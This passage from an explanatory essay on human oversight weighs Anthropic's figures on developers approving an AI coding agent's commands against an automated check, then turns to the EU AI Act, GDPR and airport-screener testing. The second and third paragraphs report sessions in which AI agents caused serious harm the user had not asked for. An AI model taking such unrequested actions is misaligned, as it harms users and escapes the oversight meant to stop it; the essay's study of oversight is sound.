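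The 13.6 per cent figure is far more informative than the 97 per cent approval rate, but it may not apply to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own code or real projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose company's database is at stake might read more closely, or less closely after months of harmless requests. The published results also omit how often testers refused safe commands.

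Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It let 116 through, and testers had refused only 6 of those, so keeping human review alongside the check would have added little in this test. The comparison again omits how many safe commands the check would have blocked.

Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions that a safety system had flagged. An AI model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. People had chosen which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison fits the experiment's results but is weaker evidence.

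### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The housing tool would probably be one, because the category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

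Article 14 also directly addresses automation bias, requiring the system's supplier to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article sets no catch rate, test or limit on how many errors may get through. A supplier might try to satisfy the requirement with a paragraph in the manual, although in Peters and Scharlau's study, an instruction to be sceptical left people's accuracy about the same. Arguably, oversight is not effective unless someone has measured its effect, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

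The article mentions overreliance but contains nothing comparable about rejecting correct output. An organisation that measured only how often its officers caught the tool's errors would be following the article's emphasis, even if those officers were also rejecting applicants whom the tool had rightly approved.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that leaves an officer with sixty files on a Thursday afternoon may struggle to show that it has provided that support. These requirements, too, set conditions for good oversight without measuring how well it works.

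None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the new dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses named in the Act's Annex III, such as the housing tool, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

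More specific requirements could still come from technical standards. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development. Suppliers must also have a plan for monitoring their systems in use. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on these plans, including a template. The standards or the guidance could call for evidence of how many errors overseers catch.

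The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so an organisation may have to show that a person was really involved. Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test of "meaningful human involvement". An officer who confirms refusals from the summary screen would have trouble meeting the European test, and a log of the documents they opened could help to show this. Neither test specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch.

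European law requires airport screeners' performance to be measured. Buser and colleagues report that screeners whose catch rate for projected images falls below a set threshold must have additional training. According to Chavaillaz and colleagues, the rules also require at least six hours of image-recognition training and testing every six months.
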